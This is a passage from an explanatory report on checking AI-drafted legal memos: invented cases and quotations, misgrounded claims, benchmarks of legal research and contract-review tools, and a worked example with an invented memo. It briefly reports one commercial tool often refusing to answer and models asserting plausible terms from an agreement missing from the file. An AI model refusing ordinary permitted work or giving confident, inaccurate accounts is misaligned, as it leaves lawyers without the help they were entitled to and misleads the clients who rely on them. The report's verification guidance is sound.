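*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) comes closer to the problem in the memo, because the models it tested chose which authorities to cite. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 21 essay questions under three sets of instructions, producing 189 answers. A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it quoted the source in a way that contradicted the original. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295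 (66.9%) were hallucinated, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%).

The articles of a major code probably appear in training text far more often than most court decisions do, which would explain much of the gap. Numbering may explain some of the rest. Articles in a code are numbered in sequence, so a wrong article number usually still belongs to a real article, whereas a made-up case reference is much less likely to match a real case.

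When Choi and colleagues gave models only the questions, o3 invented the most, getting 34.7% of its 681 mentions of laws and precedents wrong. GPT-4o got 11.7% of its 103 mentions wrong, but its answers averaged 16.2 points out of 100, against 29.8 for o3. A low rate of false citations can mean that a model cites little. When the researchers added sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes, the rate fell to 22.8% for o3 and from 14.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus. They did not supply precedents, so part of the improvement may come from the models citing the statutes in front of them. All three models are several generations old, and their rates are a poor guide to how a current model with a search tool would perform. The higher error rate for cases than for statutes is more likely to persist, at least when a model works from memory, which suggests that a reviewer who is short of time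 should start with the cases.

### The four checks and how each can fail

The reviewer looks up each cited authority in a database that played no part in producing the memo, searching once by citation and once by the names of the parties. An AI summary at the top of a web search does not count.

Even a reputable legal database can contain a fake case. The judge in *Mata* attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion as an appendix to his decision. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss such authorities, but a search for a fake case can still lead to a real opinion that mentions it. The reviewer therefore needs to find the cited decision itself, not just a mention of it.

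An empty search result does not prove that a case was invented, because courts decide many cases that no reporter prints, and databases differ in which of these they hold. Before calling a case fabricated, the reviewer should try a second database and then the court's own register, using the case number if the memo gives one. If the case still does not turn up, the court's office may be able to confirm whether it exists. Until someone produces the decision, it cannot serve as authority for the memo.

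**The name, court, date and reporter number must all belong to the same decision.** The *Federal Reporter*'s third series runs to 999 thick volumes, so a made-up volume and page number will very often fall inside some real opinion. The number ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. A New York court also decided a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* in 2008. A hurried reviewer could therefore have found the number and a similar name in two unrelated cases. A working link doesn't prove that a case exists either, because both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation.

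Some invented citation numbers are obviously implausible. English courts number their judgments in sequence each year, so [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 would have to be the 3,529th judgment of the Court of Appeal's criminal division in 2024. A reviewer could have ruled out this citation by checking the last number the court used that year. But a single wrong digit can also make the citation of a real case fail. If the name, court and year all lead to one decision, a slip is more likely than an invention, and the reviewer corrects and notes it.

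The reviewer starts by searching the cited opinion for the quotation's exact words. Square brackets, ellipses and line breaks in a scan can prevent a match even when the quotation is genuine, so an unbroken run of six or seven distinctive words is a better search term than the whole sentence. If that fails, a search of the entire database shows whether the words come from some other source, as the judges in *Farris* tried to establish. The reviewer also has to check where any match comes from, because the *Farris* opinion reprints the three invented quotations and a search for them now finds a genuine Sixth Circuit decision. Quotations from statutes, official commentary and textbooks need the same checks, since one of the three was attributed to the sentencing commentary.

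**Opening the cited page shows whether the quotation is there and who is speaking.** A citation to page 350 of *Adcock-Ladd* makes it look as though somebody has read the case, but that page exists whether or not the quoted sentence is on it. Genuine words may come from a dissent or from the losing side's argument, and so may not support the memo's claim. A quotation missing from the cited page may still be genuine, because online versions and rival printed series often number their pages differently.

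In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and to explain any discrepancies. A reviewer can ask for the same before a document is sent or filed. The copies need to come from the database because the lawyers in *Mata* also produced copies, which were of opinions ChatGPT had invented.

The checks should cover the final version of the document. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that had more of them. Social Science Space found Grammarly, a writing aid, among the tools named in hallucination incidents, so even a final AI proofread may introduce an error into a correct citation.

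### The 12 authorities in the invented memo

The memo cites three statutes and nine cases. The reviewer puts all of them through the four checks, with these invented results:

| Authority (invented example) | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 12 (statutes) | Official text contains each section as cited | Exists |
| 3, 5, 8 and 11 (cases) | All four details match; no quotation to check | Exists |
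| 4 (case) | Details match, but the quoted sentence is not in the opinion or anywhere else | Fabricated quotation |
| 6 (case) | Name, court and year match; one digit of the page number is wrong | Exists; citation corrected |
| 7 (*Marlow Castings v. Denholm Supply*) | Number leads to a marine insurance case; no database or court register has the name | Fabricated case |
| 9 (lease case) | Details match; no quotation to check | Exists |
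| 10 (unpublished case) | Missing from the first database; the court's register has it | Exists |

A reviewer who searched only by reporter number would have found a real decision for the seventh authority and might have stopped there. A reviewer who used only one database would have wrongly reported the tenth as fabricated. The ninth passes every check, but the memo cites it on share sales, which the lease decision does not cover.

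Deleting *Marlow Castings* from the memo does not fully correct it, because the statement that courts read change-of-control clauses narrowly is left without support. The lawyer must find a real authority for that statement or remove it. According to Vaquill AI, a federal court in Oregon held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that removing fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place was not a correction. Removing the quotation marks from the sentence attributed to the fourth authority is not enough either, because the model composed that sentence. The lawyer has to read the opinion before the memo can attribute even a paraphrase to the court.

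With 12 authorities, checking only a sample has little benefit. A reviewer who picked four at random would have a 210/495 chance, or about 42%, of missing both the fabricated case and the fabricated quotation.

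## Checking that real sources say what is claimed

The ninth authority in the invented memo is a real lease decision, but a reviewer has to read it to discover that it does not support the memo's point about share sales. Some courts now make lawyers check that authorities are cited accurately as well as that they exist. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began to require verification in filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

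### The forms of misgrounding

The holding of a case is what the court decided on the legal point, and a misgrounded claim can state it backwards. Magesh and colleagues give several examples from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California trial court refused to enforce a promise not to run a grocery store in a building, and the appeal court reversed. The tool reported the trial court's decision as the result of the case. This error is easy to make because appeal opinions set out the ruling under appeal and both sides' arguments before giving the court's own answer. A search can therefore find a sentence in the cited opinion that supports the wrong conclusion.

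The tool also attributed statements to the wrong speaker. It wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' rights in the digital content they created for a game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Another answer attributed a Ninth Circuit panel's ruling to the larger panel that had overruled it. Citing a dissent as the majority opinion is the same kind of mistake, because the words appear in the report of the case but are not the law.

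A dropped condition is harder to see because everything that remains is accurate. The memo's account of clause 22.4, for example, leaves out the words about competitors. A claim can also add a detail that is not in the source. Westlaw's tool referred to a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules about the legal effect of the rule's deadlines. The rule is real but contains no such paragraph.

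A claim can also match its source and still be wrong because the law has changed. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion describes the statute, but the court then struck it down.

### A correction that changed only the punctuation

Lawyers can mistake misgrounding for a typing error. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes an example in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order of 1 July in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the defendants pointed out invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief that removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He then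 insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

Even after correction, the brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have financial interests aligned with it. Will read the case and found no such principle in it. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The correction had removed the quotation marks, so the brief no longer presented the sentence as the court's wording, but it still attributed the principle to the court.

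The order also states that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not look at the authorities himself before filing. The judge later ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients won the fee dispute despite the brief's misdescribed authorities.

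### How often commercial research tools got the law wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of AI tools sold to lawyers. They wrote or adapted just over 200 questions about US law and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not select the ones that produced errors. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4%.

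Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on slightly more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate and properly supported answer to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20%, mostly because it refused to answer or gave no citation. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than all three.

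These rates include false statements as well as misgrounding. The graders assessed grounding only for correct answers, so they recorded a false answer with a misused citation only as false. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make at least one mistake.

The products have changed since then. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to have tested older versions. It also notes that the lawyer in *Farris* apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025. One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, but this one shows that newer products still produce such errors.

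### Eight retrieval systems, claim by claim

Grading whole answers doesn't show how much of each answer is wrong. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026), a study of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also counted individual claims. It used 317 questions with expert-approved answers, 149 in English about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

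The eight systems combined two search methods with four models. BM25 searches by keyword and E5 by embedding. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and the small Llama 3.1 8B. A claim counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. These are the systems with the lowest and highest claim-level rates for each law:

| System | Law | Average claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one hallucinated claim |
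|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with Llama | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| BM25 with GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 with Llama | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

Of the first system's claims, 98.5% were accurate, but one in five of its answers contained an error. Of the 30 GDPR answers in which that system hallucinated, 15 contained a single bad claim. If an 18-claim answer contained one bad claim, a reviewer who checked four claims at random would miss it 78% of the time.

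The search method made a large difference even with the same model. When GPT-5 received its GDPR passages from E5 instead of BM25, its claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, although its answers were shorter. The model a legal product uses is therefore a poor guide to the product's error rate.

Das and colleagues also report separate rates for contradicted claims, which they consider more serious than unsupported ones. On the GDPR, the evidence contradicted 1.5% of claims from GPT-5 with E5, so most of its combined rate of 5.6% came from unsupported claims. With BM25, contradictions made up 0.9 percentage points of the combined 1.5%. The civil code figures can't be separated this way because, for five of the eight systems, the rate for contradicted claims is higher than the combined rate, which is impossible if both rates count the same claims. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

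Some questions contained a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. A good answer corrects the mistake, but many systems accepted it and described the imaginary procedure. The original set had only 13 such questions, and GPT-5 with BM25 answered all 13 without a hallucinated claim.

That result did not hold when Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 142 further questions, which a legal expert from outside the team wrote with many more false premises. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR, compared with 15.6% for general research questions. All six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions for the GDPR, as did four of the six for the civil code.

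Magesh and colleagues had found the opposite, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. This may be partly because they accepted a refusal as correct on those questions if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant source. Whichever finding holds, a reviewer should read the question as well as the answer. If the buyer's lawyer had asked why the agreement lets the supplier terminate after any change of control, the memo's mistake would have come from the question.

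Das and colleagues used models older than those now on sale and left expert review of the hallucination labels to future work. But the gap between the claim-level and answer-level rates will appear with any model when a long answer contains many claims and any one of them can be wrong.

### How well models detect misgrounding

A model that can misread a source while writing may also misread it while checking. Demir and Canbaz measured this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim resembles the short description that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the contract was void".

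They used Gemini 3 Flash to extract more than 700 such descriptions from 85 real briefs. After removing direct quotations and simple factual summaries, they kept 180 as examples of style. They then had a model write up to ten accurate claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, which gave 849 supported claims. The model used these to produce twice as many claims that the opinion contradicts ("refuted") and an equal number that the opinion neither supports nor contradicts ("not found"). It had the whole opinion in its context, so the false claims keep to the subject and vocabulary of the case.

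Seven models each received the full opinion, one claim and a short instruction to choose among the three labels. They chose correctly for 81% to 97% of claims. Demir and Canbaz put more weight on the false entailment rate, which is the share of bad claims that a checker accepts:

P(judged supported | not supported) = bad claims judged supported ÷ all bad claims

| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | All bad claims accepted |
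|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% | 3.47% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% | 3.97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% | 4.36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.95% | 12.60% | 6.17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% | 8.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% | 9.98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% | 19.21% |

On average, the seven models marked 15.4% of claims absent from the opinion as supported, compared with 4.3% of claims the opinion contradicted. Without Llama, the first figure falls to about 9.9%. The rate for all bad claims, in the last column, depends on the mix of the two types, and PARCEL has two contradicted claims for every absent one. The models would therefore miss a larger share of errors than that column suggests in a memo whose errors are mostly unsupported additions.

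The gap probably exists because a single sentence can expose a contradiction, while a checker has to consider the entire opinion to establish that something is missing from it. The models did best on claims that altered a condition (97% correct) or reversed an outcome (96%). They dropped to 86% on claims that confused the majority with the dissent, because the answer then depends on who wrote a passage as well as what it says. They did worst, averaging 72%, on claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the opinion never cites.

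Models also accepted true statements that the cited source did not contain. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the section number of the traffic law, but most models marked the description as supported. PARCEL's label is strict, since the description is accurate and many lawyers would accept it. But a checker that fills gaps from its training will also do so when its knowledge is wrong or out of date. A reviewer who finds such a claim can fix it by citing the statute as well.

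The seven models often failed on different claims. At least three were wrong on each of 290 claims, but all seven were wrong on only eight. Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, for example by majority vote. A vote among all seven would have been wrong on 158 claims, or 4.65%, while the best single model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on about 3%. Disagreement is more useful as a signal that a person should read the source, though it would not have flagged the eight claims that all seven models got wrong.

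Gemini 3 Flash helped to prepare the test material, which may have raised its score. PARCEL is also easier than real checking in one respect, because each claim comes with the complete text of the right opinion. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably accept fewer bad claims. The order of difficulty seems more likely to hold than the exact rates.

### Checking the memo claim by claim

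The reviewer first splits the memo into claims. The sentence "Under clause 22.4, the supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice after any change of control" contains three: the supplier has a right to terminate, the notice period is 90 days, and the right arises on any change of control. The clause supports only the first two, so a reviewer who didn't check the third would wrongly approve the sentence. For every right or duty, the reviewer should list when it applies as a separate claim.

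For each claim, the reviewer finds the passage that is supposed to support it and writes down the page. The excerpt in the AI's answer is not enough, because it may leave out an exception that follows. In a contract, the reviewer reads the whole clause, the definitions of its capitalised terms and any amendment that changes it. In a judgment, the reviewer checks whose opinion the passage comes from and whether the judge is deciding a point or reporting someone's argument. Reading the order at the end, which states whether the court upheld or reversed the decision below, would have quickly exposed the error about *Doo v. Packwood*.

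The reviewer then labels the claim supported, contradicted or absent. "Supported" means that the passage establishes the whole claim, including its scope. "Absent" takes the most work, because the reviewer has to search the full text, including for synonyms, before concluding that the source doesn't address the claim. By contrast, paragraph 3 of the second amendment is enough on its own to contradict the memo's claim that no provision requires consent.

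These labels are hard to apply to questions of interpretation, such as whether buying the manufacturer's parent company counts as a change of control. The reviewer can confirm that the memo quotes the definition in clause 1.1 correctly and should mark the interpretation as a legal judgment for the lawyer.

Checking all 40 claims takes time, but it is useful even when the system's error rate is low. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, which is the best GDPR rate in the study by Das and colleagues, and errors are independent, the chance that the memo contains at least one error is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%.

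Errors are not independent, since one misread clause can spoil several claims. For answers of 17.9 claims, the same formula predicts that about 24% will contain an error, but the figure observed in the study was 20.1%. For 40 claims, the true chance of an error is therefore probably somewhat below 45%, but still far too high to skip the check.

Using a model as the checker reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose four claims in the memo are absent from their sources and the checker accepts 9.55% of such claims, as GLM-4.7 did in PARCEL. The checker then has about a 67% chance (0.9045⁴) of catching all four and about a 33% chance of missing at least one. The chance of missing at least one is about 14% with Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 3.67%, and 93% with Llama's rate. These figures again assume independent errors.

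### Checking that the law is still in force

A claim that matches its source may still describe law that no longer applies. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that overrule or criticise it. The main US citators are KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis. A red flag on KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, but that may not be the point in the memo, so the reviewer has to read the later decision to find out.

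A case with no negative citator flag can still be cited for a rule that is no longer law. The decision that Lexis+ AI cited for the overruled abortion standard had a positive Shepard's symbol, because it was the older case on which the decision relied that had been overruled. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.*, a California case about searching cars, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* A citator search for *Lopez* would not have revealed the mistake. The reviewer needs to run the search on the case that established the rule, as well as on the one the memo cites.

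Statements of law with no citation also need checking. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software withheld citations to red-flagged cases but kept the sentences that relied on those cases. If so, readers had no source to check for the claims most likely to be out of date.

For a statute, the reviewer compares the memo with the current official text, checks when each amendment took effect and searches for decisions that struck the section down. A dispute about an old contract may depend on the law at the time of signing rather than the current text, so the reviewer should record the date for which each rule has to be valid. These checks will miss any change that the database has not yet loaded, and a memo used several weeks after the review needs a fresh search.

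The invented memo gives these results:

| Result (invented example) | Number of claims | Which claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and current | 32 | Includes the 90-day notice period and the duty to notify |
| Supported but out of date | 1 | The eighth authority, which a higher court later overruled on the point cited |
| Contradicted | 3 | Termination after any change of control; no consent needed; memo based on the full agreement |
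| Absent | 4 | Clause 17 as a limit on changes of ownership; the quotation from the fourth authority; the rule from *Marlow Castings*; the share-sale point from the lease case |

Eight of the 40 claims in the example are bad. That is 20%, far more than the 1.5% in the calculation, because the example contains every kind of error. Existence checks had already caught the quotation and *Marlow Castings*, but the lease case and the overruled decision had passed.

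The memo left out only a few words of clause 22.4, but restoring them changes the advice. If the buyer does not compete with the supplier, the supplier has no right to terminate under that clause, so the obstacle described in the memo disappears. The consent requirement on page 288, which the memo said did not exist, applies whoever the buyer is.

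## Why provisions are missed in text the system has read

The model received page 214 of the supply agreement, but the memo does not mention the discount that ends there. The memo could also have omitted the consent requirement even if the file reader had passed all 300 pages to the model.

### Provisions that do not look relevant

Lawyers name clauses by their effect, but a contract need not use those names. A promise that the customer's "present shareholders will keep a majority of its shares" restricts a change of control without using the words "change" or "control". Models recognise many such paraphrases, but they may miss the relevant one when it is among several hundred clauses, under a heading about something else.

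A definition can split one rule between distant pages. The discount in the invented agreement depends on four passages:

| Passage (invented) | Wording | What it looks like alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1.1, page 6 | "Control" means ownership of more than half of the voting shares | Standard definition |
| Clause 1.1, page 7 | "Group Purchaser" means a company under the Control of Northfield Holdings | Rule about who may place orders |
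| Schedule 6, paragraph 8, page 214 | The customer must tell the supplier if it ceases to be a Group Purchaser | Administrative duty |
| Schedule 6, paragraph 9, page 214 | The volume discount ends upon any such event | Pricing term |

Once Northfield Holdings sells the manufacturer, the manufacturer stops being a Group Purchaser and loses the discount, though none of the four passages mentions a sale. The definition also affects the advice, because if the buyer acquired Northfield itself, Northfield would still control the manufacturer and the discount would apparently survive.

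A real example of this mistake appears in the test material of *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a study of the errors models make when they lack a text's own definition of a term. For each contract question, the writer saw only one definition and one use of the term. One stored answer option said the contract did not grant rights to user guides and technical manuals, although the contract expressly granted rights to "Documentation".

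Amendments often state only the words that change. Suppose the first amendment had said "in clause 22.4, replace 'one of its competitors' with 'any person'". That line doesn't contain the word "change" or "control", but it would let the supplier terminate no matter who the buyer was. The old clause would still be in the model's input, more than 150 pages earlier, with nothing beside it to show it was out of date. The small model that Khan and T tested usually followed the earlier of two conflicting passages, which is the wrong one to follow in an amended contract.

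An exception can be just as far from its rule. A sentence on page 190 that begins "notwithstanding clause 12" overrides clause 12, but clause 12 doesn't mention the exception. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a test built on such relations, with 16 contradictions planted in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence. Each document is divided among several agents, and no agent's share contains both of the conflicting sections. Neither section is wrong on its own, so every agent could read its share perfectly and still see no conflict.

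### Long inputs and narrow summaries

A model may use a long text less well than a short one even when both fit in its context window. *Legal AI Benchmarking* (Hron, 2025) describes in-house tests at Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel. Models often worked reliably only on texts much shorter than the advertised window, and the reliable length shrank as the task became harder. Most models could find one or a few facts in several hundred thousand tokens, but they did less well when they had to track and return many different items. The buyer's question is this harder kind of task because answering it requires finding every provision with a certain effect.

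Thomson Reuters therefore kept splitting long documents into parts, although it found that giving the model the full text generally worked better than retrieval. A part that contains only Schedule 6 is short enough for close attention, but it lacks the definition on page 7.

The models Hron tested are old. In *Thomson*, a later Thomson Reuters report, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give long-context scores for ten models, most of them released in 2026. The scores range from 53.0% to 75.9%. This is again a vendor's own benchmark, and it includes the vendor's models. Length may not be the only cause of errors on long texts, but the scores show that newer models still make many of them.

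Summaries also lose provisions because they have to leave things out. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (Vals AI, February 2025) compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers. One task asked for a single paragraph on the filing requirements in a financial rule of more than 100 pages. Only one tool, Harvey Assistant, produced a perfect answer. The others commonly left out the $5,000 threshold above which advisers must report suspicious activity, so a client relying on the summary might not know which transactions to report.

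In the summarisation task, the tools included 59% to 77% of the points that law firms had listed as necessary, while the lawyers included 50%. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the lawyers often wrote very short ones. In a separate question-answering task, the lawyers correctly said that a contract allowed termination for breach but left out the period for fixing the breach, which all four tools included. Lawyers therefore omit necessary points too, and a tight word limit makes omissions more likely for both lawyers and AI tools.

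Losses compound when software summarises each part of a contract and then summarises the summaries. If each of the two stages keeps 80% of the relevant points, only 64% reach the reader. In the invented example, a first-stage summary of Schedule 6 as "prices, volume discounts and rebates" would be accurate but would omit paragraph 9, and the second stage could not recover it.

### Finding a named type of clause

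Some tests of contract review require the model to find a named type of clause, such as the governing law clause. Others require it to identify what in the contract matters to a client, or what is wrong with it, so the model has to decide for itself what to look for. The buyer's question combines the two tasks, because it names a type of provision but covers every provision with that effect, whatever it is called.

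Most tests of the first task use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which contains 510 commercial contracts. Trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages that belong to 41 categories. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and model settings on 102 of these contracts. Each model received the full contract and one question per category, with instructions to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". "No related clause" was the correct answer to about 70% of the questions.

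Liu and colleagues call it "laziness" when a model gives that answer although the contract contains a relevant clause. They also report F1, which combines precision and recall in one score, and F2, which gives recall more weight. Recall can be worked out from the two:

recall = 3 ÷ (5/F2 − 2/F1)

The last two columns below come from this calculation and assume that both scores pool all the questions.

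| Model | False "no related clause" | F1 | Implied recall | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 0.641 | 69% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 62% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 0.497 | 71% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 0.475 | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ, reasoning on | 12.5% | 0.187 | 13% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.188 | 31% | 13% |

Qwen3 8B AWQ is a small model, compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Its rate of 30.6% must be a share of the questions that had a relevant clause. Only about 30% of all questions had one, so if the rate were a share of all questions, the model would never have found a relevant clause.

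Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest models in the test, got the perfect score of 0.0% because it always returned some text when a clause existed. The measure counts only false "none" answers, so a model can return the wrong clause without hurting its score. A program that copied out the first sentence of every contract would also score 0.0%.

The same caution applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.1% rate of false "none" answers. If its recall was about 71%, then on roughly 28% of the questions with a relevant clause it returned text that did not cover the whole marked passage. Some of those answers were probably partial quotations that a lawyer would still find useful, because Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included every marked word. Gemini also returned clauses where none existed far more often than GPT-4.1 did. Turning on reasoning cut the small Qwen model's false "none"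 answers by more than half but also lowered its implied recall.

An older system shows how far a designer can raise recall by accepting lower precision. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, used a version of RoBERTa, a language model that marks passages and does not write prose, and set it to aim for 90% recall. On the 102 test contracts, it found 82.2% of the marked passages and missed 471, with a precision of 8.2%. It returned something for 45.4% of the questions that had no answer. It returned nothing for source-code escrow clauses because it had no examples from which to set a threshold. It therefore produced no false alarms for those clauses, but it missed all five passages in the one contract that had them.

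Newer figures come mostly from vendors. Chen and colleagues give "contract understanding" scores of 68.3% to 77.2% for the same ten models, without a separate rate for missed clauses. Harvey's de la Roche (2025) writes in *Contract Intelligence* that general models found only 65% to 70% of valid deal points in the company's earlier work, while its specialised agents were nearly perfect on the most valuable ones. De la Roche also reports that when a side letter incorporated terms from a main agreement that was not in the file, models made plausible claims about those terms, whereas lawyers noted that the agreement was missing. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* ranks LegalOn's own product first on all 21 types of provision, but the ranking comes from an AI judge comparing reviews and does not measure how many provisions each review missed.

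### The most-favoured-nation clause in the Vals evaluation

A most-favoured-nation clause promises one party terms at least as good as anyone else gets. It can bind a company's buyer after a takeover, so lawyers look for it in the same reviews as change-of-control clauses. One question in the Vals report asked for any such clause in a services agreement. The agreement had one but never used the term "most-favoured-nation". The clause appeared under a heading about assigning staff and promised the client access to the supplier's people on terms "no less favorable" than other customers had.

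The lawyers found the clause, but only one of the four tools, CoCounsel, did. Harvey Assistant returned an irrelevant passage, and Vincent AI and Oliver reported that there was no such clause.

Vals AI asked 30 extraction questions, on which Harvey Assistant (75.1%) and CoCounsel (73.2%) scored slightly above the lawyers (71.1%). The easy questions asked for a clause with a matching title. For example, every tool correctly copied out the section called "Assignment" when asked for the assignment clause. When asked for all text disclaiming warranties, however, each tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. A reader is less likely to question an incomplete answer like this than one saying there are no such clauses, because the text it does contain is genuine.

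Questions that covered several documents were even harder. One required 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements. CoCounsel extracted 61.7% of them correctly, the lawyers 39.2% and Oliver 11.7%.

In *'Missed-MFN-Gate' and AI Contract Review*, Waisberg repeated the most-favoured-nation question with GPT-4o. It first answered that the 79-page agreement contained no such clause, even with the relevant text pasted into the chat. Later the same day it quoted the right sentence but still answered that the agreement had no explicit clause of that type. Waisberg runs Zuva, a competing vendor, and reports that Zuva's tool found the clause every time. The test is weak evidence about GPT-4o in general, because he used one contract and has a commercial interest in the result, but it shows that a second run can return a provision that the first one missed. In his experience, AI systems also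 have trouble identifying change-of-control clauses reliably.

The four products have changed since February 2025. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Vals AI's next report, from October 2025, found that AI matched or beat lawyers on accuracy in legal research. That finding does not update the extraction results.

### Finding what matters or what is wrong

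Models score lower when they aren't told which clause to look for. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a model for Japanese law, includes a review test based on model contracts from the Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry. The test scores each review against a checklist drawn from the official commentary on the contracts. Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points, and the open models tested covered between 17% and 27%. Many points concerned consequences for a start-up, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale or stock-market listing. Finding those requires an understanding of the client's goals as well as the text of the clause.

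Other tests require models to find mistakes in the contract itself. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scrubbing, lawyers' term for the last check before signing. Experienced lawyers wrote the contracts and put errors in them, such as misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. Four of the six authors also worked on the Thomson Reuters report by Chen and colleagues, so this is best read as another vendor's benchmark.

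The ICML conference version of *ContractScrub* reports that only one model had a macro average recall above 0.60, while the version of 20 August 2026 reports that only one reached 0.75. Newer models may explain the change. A macro average gives each category equal weight, however many errors it contains, so a model that does well only on the most common kind of error gets a low score. For example, if a model finds 90 of 100 wrong cross-references but only two of ten misused definitions, it has found 84% of all the errors, but its macro average recall is 55%.

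For *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues used AI to alter more than 7,500 contracts. They introduced five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, faulty structure and contradiction. Some flaws of each kind conflicted with the rest of the contract, and others conflicted with the law. An omission here is a necessary term missing from the contract. In a casino dispute that the paper mentions, a missing waiver of liability for indirect losses cost a contractor $14.5 million, more than 20 times its fee.

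In the simplest task, four models saw the original and the altered contract and answered yes or no to whether there was a discrepancy. In the CUAD material, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 92% of the omissions that conflicted with the law and 96% of those that conflicted with the contract, with a precision of about 49%. Its recall, precision and accuracy together imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw, so its answers barely distinguished flawed contracts from unflawed ones. GPT-4o-mini detected about half of the omissions, with a precision of about 37%. All four models are old, and later ones may well do better, but high recall on a yes-or-no question would still be impossible to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

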